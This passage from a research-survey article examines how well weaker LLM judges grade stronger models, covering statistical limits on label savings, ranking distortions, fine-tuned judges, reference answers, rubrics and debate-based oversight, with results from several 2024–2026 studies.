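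The main theorem is that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half if the judge's agreement rate lies between 0.5 and $b$. In that case, 1,000 expert labels combined with the judge's labels can never be worth more than 2,000 expert labels alone. A judge in this range disagrees with the experts at least as often as the graded model is wrong. It therefore agrees with them no more often than a program that accepts every answer, which would have an agreement rate of exactly $b$.

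Such a judge can still provide some information, but it must reject at least one correct answer for every wrong answer it catches. Otherwise, its agreement rate would be above $b$. The judge with 90% agreement in the table comes close to the limit. In every 100 answers, it catches all ten wrong ones but also rejects ten correct ones.

The theorem doesn't cover the judge with 97.2% agreement, because that judge makes far fewer mistakes than the graded model. Dorner and colleagues also give a limit for such judges. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the graded model, the correction can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most four, and if it makes a quarter as many, by a factor of at most eight.

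A low true negative rate limits the savings further. For any judge whose balanced accuracy is at least 50%, $\rho^2$ is at most the lower of $p$ and $q$. A judge that catches a quarter of the wrong answers, like many that Jain and colleagues tested on feedback for student programs, can therefore make 1,000 labels worth at most 1,333. For the judge in the first section's table, which had 91% raw agreement, the maximum is about 1,080. Because a strong model's mistakes are harder to detect, judges tend to save the fewest labels on the models that developers most want to test.

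### Results on real benchmarks and the exceptions

Dorner and colleagues measured these correlations on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions of fact, using each judge's own answers in place of the answer key. A judge doubled the value of the labels only when it was a leading model grading the far weaker Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 fell short of doubling it even when grading Llama 3 70B, a weaker model, and many of the values were much lower.

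The results on MT-Bench, the 80 questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote, are closer to everyday use, because a judge usually reads the answers it grades. GPT-4 chose between two models' answers, and Dorner and colleagues compared its choices with the majority vote of the experts. For some graded models, GPT-4's choices nearly doubled the value of the expert labels, but they didn't fully double it for any model.

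The researchers tried two ways to make the judge more useful. They had Llama 3.1 405B give the probability that an answer was right instead of a yes or no, which always helped. The value of the labels slightly more than doubled for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for Claude 3.5, which is more accurate. They also split MMLU into its 57 subjects, since a judge that is weaker overall might be stronger in some of them. The value of the labels did not double in any subject when GPT-4 graded the stronger Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, but it did in 6 subjects when Claude graded GPT-4.

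These models are from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to newer models too, as long as the judge is no better at judging than the graded model is at the task. Dorner and colleagues point out that a weaker model may not meet this condition when judging is much easier than doing the task, and it could then save far more than half of the labels. A judge with an answer key may be in that position, because comparing two answers is usually easier than finding one. They also expect larger savings where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge, and they note that companies still need to evaluate weaker models, which companies often use to save money.

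The proof that no method does better also applies only to unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias to get an estimate that varies less from sample to sample. Their method estimates the graded model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, considering only error rates within a range that the labelled answers make plausible. The range narrows as more answers are labelled.

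The method lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier corrections. A version that treats answers separately according to the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. If the error is mostly random, 40% more labels would also reduce it by about 30%. The developers still need experts with either version.

### Why a ranking can survive a biased judge

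Rearranging the formula for the judge's average score shows what its errors do to a ranking:

$$\text{score reported} = (1-q) + (p+q-1)\,b$$

If $p$ and $q$ are the same for every graded model and add up to more than 1, the reported score always rises with the true score. With enough answers, the judge then ranks the models correctly, even though its scores are wrong and the gaps between them are too small. Thakur and colleagues compare such a judge to a very strict teacher who marks everyone down but still puts the class in the right order.

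Rankings can become unreliable when the judge's error rates differ between models. For example, suppose a judge answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 60 right and 20 more, and Model B gets those 80 right and 10 more. The judge then grades both models against its own answers.

| Number of questions | Judge | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | right | right | right |
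| 20 | wrong | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **True score** | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| **Score against the judge's answers** | | 80 | 70 |

Model A matches the judge on the 60 questions that both get right and on 20 that both get wrong, for a score of 80. Model B matches it on the same 60 and on only 10 that both get wrong, for a score of 70, so Model B ranks second even though it is the better model. Every question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against the model, and a perfect model would score only 60.

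Expert labels would correct this on average, but the judge would add almost nothing to the estimate's precision. With the judge's scores, 1,000 expert labels would give the same precision as at most 1,067 labels alone for model A and 1,050 for model B.

Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if the better models are right on every question the judge gets right. They chose that condition because earlier research had found that the better of two classifiers is mostly right where the other is. With more than two options, two models can give different wrong answers, so the reversal is weaker. Using Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for the ten best models on MMLU in July 2024 badly disturbed their ranking but did not reverse it. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of those questions correctly.

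The same researchers also simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, and it ranked the models on MMLU almost perfectly. So where a judge's errors fall can matter more than how many it makes. On the 100 yes-or-no questions above, a judge with random errors would give model A 56 points and model B 58 on average, which keeps the order right but shrinks the gap from ten points to two. Only ten questions separate the models, and the judge would favor B on about six of them, so chance could easily reverse the ranking. Chance matters much less on MMLU, which has thousands of questions.

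Developers can't tell from an agreement rate which of these situations they are in. If a judge agrees with the experts on 85% of each model's answers, its score for one model can be up to 15 points too high and its score for another up to 15 points too low. In the worst case, it could misrank two models that are almost 30 points apart. To guarantee the correct ranking of models two points apart, it would need to agree with the experts on 99% of each model's answers. The worst case is rare in practice, and several studies have found that judges rank models much better than it suggests.

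### Small judges that rank well

Thakur and colleagues had judges grade nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions and compared the resulting rankings with those from human graders. Mistral 7B agreed only moderately with the human graders on individual answers (Scott's pi of 0.66), but its ranking correlated with theirs at 0.98. GPT-4 Turbo was much more accurate on individual answers, but its ranking correlation was about the same as Mistral 7B's. The best Llama judges had lower ranking correlations than either.

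A program that only checked whether the response contained the reference answer did just as well, with a ranking correlation of 0.99, so this particular ranking took little skill. The graded models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, and every judge had the reference answers. The judges were also worse at distinguishing among the poorer models than among the better ones.

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, judges without reference answers compared pairs of models on three sets of maths problems. The researchers counted a judge as right about a pair if it chose the better model's answers more often. Judges with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters were right about more than 90% of pairs, and larger judges were right about almost all of them. But when only one of the two models had solved a problem, the small judges identified the right answer about 47% to 61% of the time. They could also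 answer "both" or "neither", so guessing would score below 50%.

These judges ranked models well partly because they preferred the stronger model's answers, right or wrong. When only the weaker model was right, they often chose its answer less than 20% of the time. This bias is a serious fault when a judge has to pick the right answer, but it helps when the task is only to pick the better model. If one model solves 80% of the problems and another solves 60%, a judge that always prefers the first model's style will rank them correctly without checking any mathematics.

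But a ranking that depends on how competent an answer sounds is fragile. A weak model that has learned to write like a strong one could rank too high, and a strong model with an unfamiliar style could rank too low. The study's 90% figure includes many easy pairs, because the eight models ranged from about 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. It doesn't show that a 7B judge can separate two leading models that are a point or two apart.

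The same judges were much less useful for choosing answers. When Llama 3.1 70B picked between two models' answers to each problem, the chosen answers were on average only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than those of the better model alone. With Qwen2.5 14B as the judge, the gain was 0.9 points. A majority vote among the two models' answers and the judge's own answer worked at least as well on average.

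### Earlier models ranking later ones

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) reports a harder test for weaker judges. It examines whether older models can measure the ability of newer ones on benchmarks that have become too easy to separate them. For each half-year, the researchers took eight new models and seven or eight from the half-year before. They kept only questions that the three best older models had all answered correctly. The judge was one of those three models. It read two correct solutions to the same question, in both orders, and chose the one it thought came from the more capable model.

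To turn these choices into scores, the researchers first had the judge compare the older models with one another. They already knew how able those models were, so they could measure how strongly the judge's choices responded to a difference in ability:

$$\log\frac{\text{wins of one model}}{\text{wins of the other}} \approx k \times (\text{difference in ability})$$

A large $k$ means the judge nearly always prefers the better model. After estimating $k$, the researchers compared each new model with the older ones and inferred its ability from how often it won. This lets the judge place a new model well above every model it has seen, including itself. They then checked the estimates against the new models' results on harder questions, which the judge had not seen.

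Across 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, and four subjects, the mean squared error of the ability estimates was 0.26, compared with 1.37 when every new model was assumed to be as able as the average older one. When the judges instead read one solution at a time and rated the model's ability from 1 to 10, the error was 1.01, which was not significantly better than that assumption.

Scoring and ranking can give different results, as one physics question shows. Two models, gpt-oss-20b and the more capable GLM-5.2, both found the right energy levels of a simple quantum system. The judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, gave each solution 6 out of 10. When it compared them side by side, it preferred GLM-5.2's in both orders because that solution derived the result step by step, while gpt-oss-20b mostly recalled it. The judge picked the better model without checking the solution properly, since it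 missed a slip in GLM-5.2's derivation, which gave the sum of two squares as 1 instead of 2.

The comparisons did not become less accurate as the new models' lead over the old ones grew. In coding, they also beat the simple assumption for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the judge could not see those models' reasoning. This is good evidence that a weaker judge can recognise a stronger model.

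It does not contradict the results of Dorner and colleagues, because the judge's task is easier here. The judge is one of the models that had already solved every question, so it never has to grade an answer to a question it can't solve. The researchers also use the known abilities of the older models as a form of ground truth. They avoid needing new labels for every model by assuming that the judge will respond to new models as it did to old ones. Dorner and colleagues don't make that assumption, so their method needs expert labels for every new model.

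The assumption failed badly in early 2025, when the first open reasoning models appeared. In maths, judges from late 2024 estimated ability with a mean squared error of 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. They placed all five reasoning models between 2.1 and 3.0 points too low on the ability scale, on which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are about 2.2 points apart in maths. Hiding the reasoning from the judge only roughly halved the error, so the length of the new solutions was not the only problem.

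The method was also unreliable in science and maths more generally. It failed to beat the simple assumption in four of the ten cases tested in those subjects, and its overall advantage was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Even in coding, where it worked best, the typical error was about 0.4 on a scale where models from early 2026 ranged from about 0.9 to 1.9. That is accurate enough to tell one generation of models from the next, but often not to rank two close competitors. Comparing more solutions helped less and less, because the judge's systematic biases remained.

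### Fine-tuned judges and newer models

Developers can fine-tune a smaller model on examples of good judging instead of prompting a general one. The examples must come from models that already exist, so the judge may become less accurate when newer models arrive. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of accuracy in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*.

The researchers divided nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition maths problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. Most of the strong models were also newer. From each model's answers, they made pairs with one right and one wrong answer to the same problem. They then fine-tuned three judges, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion, on pairs from the weak group. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

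The researchers trained three judges with each of three methods: imitating good judgements, learning to prefer good judgements to bad ones, and a combination of the two. In all nine combinations, the judge was less accurate on the strong group's answers than on the weak group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The largest judge had both the smallest drop and the largest, depending on the training method, so a bigger judge did not reliably keep more of its accuracy on the strong group's answers.

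Retraining the judges on the strong group's answers raised their accuracy on those answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Imitation alone brought the least improvement. Judges retrained with preferences between good and bad judgements were slightly better on strong answers than the old judges had been on weak ones, so difficulty alone does not explain why the old judges did worse on strong answers. They had learned to recognise the kinds of mistakes that weak models make, and much of that did not carry over to the strong models' answers.

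Developers don't have to train a new judge from scratch each time models improve. When Singh and colleagues continued training the old judges on the strong group's answers, two of the three became about as accurate on those answers as judges trained on them from scratch. Judges trained only on strong answers also remained usable for older models. Their accuracy on the weak group's answers ranged from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above that of judges trained to grade those answers.

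New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new models did. The judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on questions they had never seen than on new answers to questions from their training, and the 24-billion-parameter judge usually lost the most. A fine-tuned judge that does well on a familiar test may therefore do noticeably worse on the next one, even if the graded models stay the same. The models in the strong group date from 2024 and early 2025 and solved at most half of the problems, so the drop could be quite different for a judge grading the leading models of late 2026.

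### Weaker judges often give higher scores

In *EnterpriseClawBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out 120 office tasks taken from a company's records, such as analysing spreadsheets or writing project reports. They tested 32 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use files and tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main judge, and other models also graded the same work. Less capable judges generally gave higher scores than strong ones, so the researchers warn against putting scores from different judges on one leaderboard.

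The capable judges still agreed on which systems belonged near the top and bottom of the ranking, and differed most on the middle. Sonnet 4.6 also ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first, ahead of every entry that used Sonnet, so a judge can rank another model above itself on open-ended work.

Leniency towards wrong answers is one likely reason for the higher scores. Thakur and colleagues estimated it with a simple model in which a judge either reaches the right verdict or guesses. When Mistral 7B guessed, it accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers conclude that small judges are more lenient, but their estimates don't follow size closely. Llama 3 70B accepted 90% of the answers it guessed on, while JudgeLM 7B, a small model trained as a judge, accepted only 19%.

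The judges differed more clearly in how often they had to guess. Mistral 7B guessed on about 30% of answers, while GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B guessed on about 13%. Llama 2 70B, an older model, guessed on 34% despite having ten times as many parameters as Mistral 7B. Leniency does more damage when a judge guesses more often, and in these estimates how often a judge guesses depends more on its ability than on its size.

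A stricter judge isn't always more accurate, though. Zhong and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.6's scores with people's on 48 pieces of work. On the 24 that Sonnet graded as text, its average score was close to theirs (0.50 against 0.48), with a rank correlation of 0.79. On the 24 that it graded from images, such as slides and web pages, its average was 0.49 against people's 0.67, and the correlation was −0.26. GPT-5.4 largely agreed with Sonnet on visual work, with a correlation of 0.87 across 1,428 cases. The human sample is small, but it suggests that two capable judges can agree closely with each other and still be wrong by human standards.

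## How reference answers and rubrics let a weaker judge grade a stronger model

GPT-4o rejected a correct solution to the puzzle about two bags of balls because it made a mistake in its own working. With the reference answer in its prompt, it would only have had to find the final answer in the solution and recognise that 2/6 equals 1/3.

A judge with a reference answer can compare answers instead of solving the problem itself, so it makes different mistakes. It can pick out the wrong part of a long response as the final answer, misjudge whether two expressions are equal, or follow a reference that is itself wrong. Comparing is usually much easier than solving, and an expert's answer greatly improved GPT-4o's judging in Krumdick and colleagues' test. But two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how capable a judge with a reference has to be.

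### Cheap judges on exam questions

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) argues that a cheap model with the official answer grades as reliably as an expensive one. Lin built a tool that turns published exam papers into benchmarks. An expensive model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads each paper once and extracts the questions, official answers and marking criteria. Cheaper models then do all the grading.

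To test this arrangement, Lin chose 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams in eight subjects, including physics, geography and Chinese. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-tier Anthropic model, answered every question at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which produced six sets of answers. The same six configurations then graded every set three times. Lin added a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers as controls. The judges always gave the blank sheet zero and gave the official answers an average of 99% of full marks.

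Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variance in scores that reflects differences between answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The judge term is large if some judges are stricter overall than others, and the last term covers disagreements over particular answers. An ICC of 1 means it makes no difference which judge grades an answer.

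The answer being graded explained 95.6% of the variance in marks, while the choice of judge explained only 0.2%. More reasoning raised the score for Luna's answers from 79% to 93%, but when Luna was the judge, its average mark was almost the same at low and high reasoning effort.

Lin also had six expensive judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at the same three effort settings, grade each set once. On a typical answer, their marks were 3.0 to 3.9 percentage points away from the cheap judges' consensus. Each cheap judge's marks were 2.3 to 4.2 points away from the consensus of the other cheap judges, so the expensive judges differed from the cheap ones about as much as the cheap ones differed from one another.

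To find out which part of the rubric mattered, Lin removed parts of it for 12 of the questions and had the six cheap judges grade the answers again.

| What the judge had | Reliability (ICC) | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +1.6 points |
| Neither | 0.628 | +7.4 points |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability, but also removing the official answer cut it from 0.888 to 0.628. That means the judges' disagreements became almost five times as large relative to the differences between answers.

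Removing the official answer did the most damage on questions the judges could not work out for themselves. On those, the spread of the six writers' scores shrank to about a third of its earlier width. On a maths question and one of the civics questions, which the judges could work out, the spread stayed as wide as before. Because judges now had to solve the questions themselves, their ability mattered again, and so did reasoning effort. Without the official answer, Luna's marks were 14.3 points from the full-rubric consensus at low effort and 11.4 points at high effort.

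No person graded any of these answers, so the reliability figures measure only how much the judges agree with one another, not whether they are right. The two control sheets rule out gross failures, but they are also the easiest to grade. The 95.6% partly reflects the choice of questions, because Lin treats each model's response to each question as a separate answer. Some of that variance is therefore the difference between questions every model found easy and questions every model found hard.

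The sample is also small. Only five of the 12 questions in the rubric test separated the writers well enough to show an effect on the spread of scores, and three of the other seven were essay questions with no official answer. The six writers' essays scored within 4 points of one another whatever guidance the judges had. Without human graders, nobody can tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't distinguish them.

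Lin's evidence on weak judges grading strong models is indirect, because two cheaper models, Luna and Sonnet 5, wrote all the answers. Lin found that frontier judges added little when grading those answers, but didn't test cheap judges on frontier models' answers.

### When the comparison is hard

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) used two judges to grade leading models on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level maths problems. One of the judges failed even though it had the reference answers. Omni-MATH's makers had also trained a judge for it, Omni-Judge, a cheap open model that compares a model's answers with the reference answers.

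A mathematician first reviewed every problem by hand. The revised set, Omni-MATH-2, has 647 edited problems and excludes 247 that lacked a figure, required a proof or were otherwise unsuitable for checking against a final answer. Five models answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini graded the answers. The last two columns give Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's, in percentage points.

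| Graded model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge | Gap, easiest quarter | Gap, hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −2.5 | −6.7 |

With GPT-5 mini as the judge, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first by 3 points. With Omni-Judge, it was more than 3 points behind Kimi K2 Thinking and level with GPT-5. For every model except GPT-5, the judges' scores differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems. GPT-5's gap was the same size on the easiest and hardest quarters, but the judge that gave it the higher score on one gave it the lower score on the other.

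Two judges can give a model similar total scores and still disagree on many of its answers. The two judges' scores for GPT-5 are only a point apart, but their verdicts differed on 338 of its answers, or 8%. Given the totals, Omni-Judge must have rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected, so most of the disagreements cancelled out.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of those 338 disagreements. In 14 of them, the problem or its reference answer was faulty. The mathematicians found a judge at fault in 84 of the others. Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of those 84 (96.4%), usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal.

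That percentage is a share of the disagreements, not of all verdicts. If the sample was typical, Omni-Judge was wrong in about 270 of the 338 disagreements, which means it was wrong on 6.5% of GPT-5's answers. That error rate might be tolerable if it were the same for every model, but the table suggests that it varies between models.

Some of Omni-Judge's mistakes were elementary. In a problem about the height of a cone, the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6 and GPT-5's answer was (3 + √93)/6. These are the same number, since 1/2 is 3/6, but Omni-Judge marked GPT-5's answer wrong.

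Other comparisons are maths problems in their own right. One question takes the numbers 1 to $n$ in any order, $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and adds up the smaller of $a_i$ and $2i-1$ for every position $i$. The task is to find the lowest total that any order can give. The reference answer and GPT-5's answer were

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(n+1-i,\;2i-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left\lceil\frac{n(n+1)}{3}\right\rceil$$

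where the brackets around the second formula mean rounding up. The two look nothing alike. For $n = 7$, the first formula pairs 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 with 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and takes the smaller number from each pair, which gives 1 + 3 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 19. The second gives 56/3, or 18.67, which rounds up to 19.

One matching value doesn't prove that the formulas always agree. For that, the judge has to see that the odd numbers are the smaller ones up to position $m$, where $m$ is $(n+2)/3$ rounded down. The first $m$ odd numbers add up to $m^2$, and the remaining terms count down from $n-m$ to 1, so the sum is

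$$m^2 + \frac{(n-m)(n-m+1)}{2}$$

If $n = 3t$, then $m = t$ and the total is $3t^2 + t$, which is exactly $n(n+1)/3$. The case $n = 3t+2$ also gives exactly $n(n+1)/3$. When $n = 3t+1$, the total is one third more than $n(n+1)/3$, which equals $n(n+1)/3$ rounded up.

Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer on the grounds that it involved rounding and the reference answer did not. GPT-5 mini accepted it after checking where the sum splits. According to GPT-5 mini, GPT-5's working also contained the sum in the same form as the reference, which would have made the comparison easier.

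A capable judge can also make mistakes by trusting the reference answer. One problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers $m$ and $n$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The reference lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many others, such as 9 and 2, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete set. GPT-5 mini was told to treat the reference as correct, so it marked the answer wrong. Omni-Judge accepted it, but only because GPT-5's solutions included the four listed pairs. The mathematicians found wrong or incomplete reference answers in 11 of their 100 cases.

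The mathematicians examined only answers from GPT-5, a larger model from the same company as GPT-5 mini, so the audit doesn't show how well GPT-5 mini graded other companies' models, even though it looks very good here. The audit also covered only disagreements between the two judges, so it missed any answer that both misgraded. Such errors did occur among the problems that the researchers had set aside. On 28 problems with a missing figure, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

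The difficulty of the comparison for the judge seems to explain the results of both studies better than the judge's strength relative to the graded model, although the title of the study suggests that trouble begins when the graded model overtakes its judge. GPT-5 mini graded GPT-5 well despite being a cheaper version of it, while Omni-Judge had trouble with a fraction that would have been no easier if a weaker model had written it. Lin's cheap judges were capable models of 2026, and most of their comparisons were probably easy for them, so stronger judges had little to add. Lin doesn't establish how much weaker a judge could be before its grading suffered, but Omni-Judge's result suggests that there is a limit.

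A stronger model can still be harder to grade if it solves problems whose answers are complicated formulas. Benchmark designers can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for answers that are easy to compare, such as whole numbers.

### Rubrics for answers that can take many forms

A reference answer describes one solution, and many tasks have several good ones. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the evidence on grading written legal answers and concluded that a task-specific rubric does the most to bring a judge's grades close to human ones. In one of the studies, GPT-5 graded German law exams. When it was given a sample solution and a marking scheme, its agreement with the human graders (weighted kappa) rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law.

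The marking scheme helped more than the sample solution, which is the opposite of what Lin found. A likely reason is that a law student can reach a defensible conclusion by a route the sample solution doesn't take. The result may not generalize, because the study had only 87 student scripts and the same aids lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

A judge with a detailed rubric can also miss a basic error. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, a judge had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for three model-written rulings, but it scored them 85 to 90 out of 100. The exam committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, scoring them between 8 and 37.

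Rubrics can also break one large judgement into many small ones. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how small a judge can be when it only has to decide whether an answer meets a single criterion. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters and took GPT-4o's verdicts as the target. They read the judges' verdicts either from their written output or from their internal activations, using a probe trained on GPT-4o's labels for the latter.

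| Judge size | General tasks, written | General tasks, probe | Science, written | Science, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.370 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.518 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.790 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.888 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.864 |

(The figures for general tasks are accuracy, with more weight on the more important criteria. Those for science are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".)

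Size mattered a great deal when the judges wrote out their verdicts and much less with the probe. The smallest judges evidently had much of the information they needed but often failed to turn it into a correct verdict. On the general tasks, fine-tuning raised the 1.7B judge's score for written verdicts from 0.518 to 0.902, just above the score of the 8B judge without fine-tuning. On science questions, it raised the 1.7B judge's score only to 0.708.

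Xie and colleagues then used these judges to train a 4-billion-parameter model on science questions, rewarding it for each criterion its answers met. With the 1.7B probe as judge, the model's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With the 8B judge's written verdicts, it rose to 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long as with the 1.7B probe. A judge with fewer than half the parameters of the model it was grading therefore gave useful feedback. The 8B probe raised the score only to 0.506, even though it was slightly more accurate than the 1.7B probe on fixed answers. The researchers suggest that the larger probe gave too many answers nearly full marks, so the rewards did less to separate good answers from better ones.

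GPT-4o supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final results, so these scores mostly measure how well a small judge imitates GPT-4o. People preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's in 72 of 100 blind comparisons, which provides some independent support. The 1.7B probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741 on answers from unfamiliar models.

### Paying more for a rubric judge

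Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, checked rubric judges against human labels. They used 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from nine sets that include chemistry answers, health advice, dialogues and essays by English learners. They also compared three cheap judges with higher-priced models from the same makers.

| Higher-priced judge | Cheaper judge | Cost at list prices | Difference in accuracy | Difference without the essays |
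|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.0 times | +2.1 points | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.0 times | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.5 times | +3.4 | +1.5 |

Three pairs of judges on nine sets make 27 comparisons. The higher-priced judge was more accurate in 14 of them and less accurate in 11, with a median difference of half a point in its favour. Only two differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Both were gains on the learners' essays, where the lower-priced judges had very low accuracy. Terra gave the same level as the human raters 20% of the time and Luna 14%, while individual human raters matched the average of their colleagues 51% of the time.

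The chemistry and health answers came with checklists of specific items. On these answers, each higher-priced judge matched the cheaper judge from the same model family or beat it by at most 1.6 points.

Two of the three pairs don't isolate the effect of price, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro are older than the cheaper models they were paired with. Terra and Luna were released together, so they give the cleanest comparison. The study did not include GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in that series, so a larger increase in capability might still have helped.

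The human labels also show why agreement among judges, Lin's main yardstick, is not enough. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at 84 errors that Jev, a cheap classifier, had made with high confidence. The cheap language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, and the higher-priced ones did so in 95%. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubrics left out. But if a rubric leaves something out, a higher-priced judge using the same rubric is unlikely to supply it.

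### Debate between stronger models

When nobody has a reference answer or a good rubric, stronger models may be able to supply some of what a weak judge lacks by debating in front of it. In a debate, two models defend different answers and the judge picks one. The hope is that refuting a false claim is easier than making it convincing.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The questions came from nine tasks, and each had one right and one wrong answer. The researchers compared debate with judges answering alone and with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer that is right half the time.

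Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. They clearly did better with debate than alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. Even then, giving the judge the article worked better. When everyone had the same information, as in the maths and logic questions, weaker judges gained little or nothing from debate. The debaters seem to have helped mostly by quoting the article, and much less through their reasoning.

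Debate offered some protection against a strong model's mistakes. When a model chose a side and argued for it alone, judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges followed the model's choice much less often when it was wrong, but also slightly less often when it was right.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the gains were larger, and the critic had more freedom. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle. The critic, another copy of the same model, decided for itself whether the solution was right and gave its reasons to a weaker judge. The table shows how much the judge's macro-F1 improved over a version in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

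| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved by critic's model | Solved by judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

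(The gain for Qwen3.5 35B as judge was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.)

A stronger critic was not enough by itself. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic solved more problems than the judge but was no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also checked less when they had a critic. gpt-oss 20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With just five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't say whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more.

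Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the judge's accuracy was within 3 points of the critic's. Developers who trust the stronger model could therefore get about the same accuracy by using it as the judge. Debate is more useful to developers who don't want to rely on the stronger model's verdict alone.

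Weak judges can also do worse after a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false claim about little-known developments in science and technology. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% before the debate to 90% after it. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of the other three commercial models did not change significantly.

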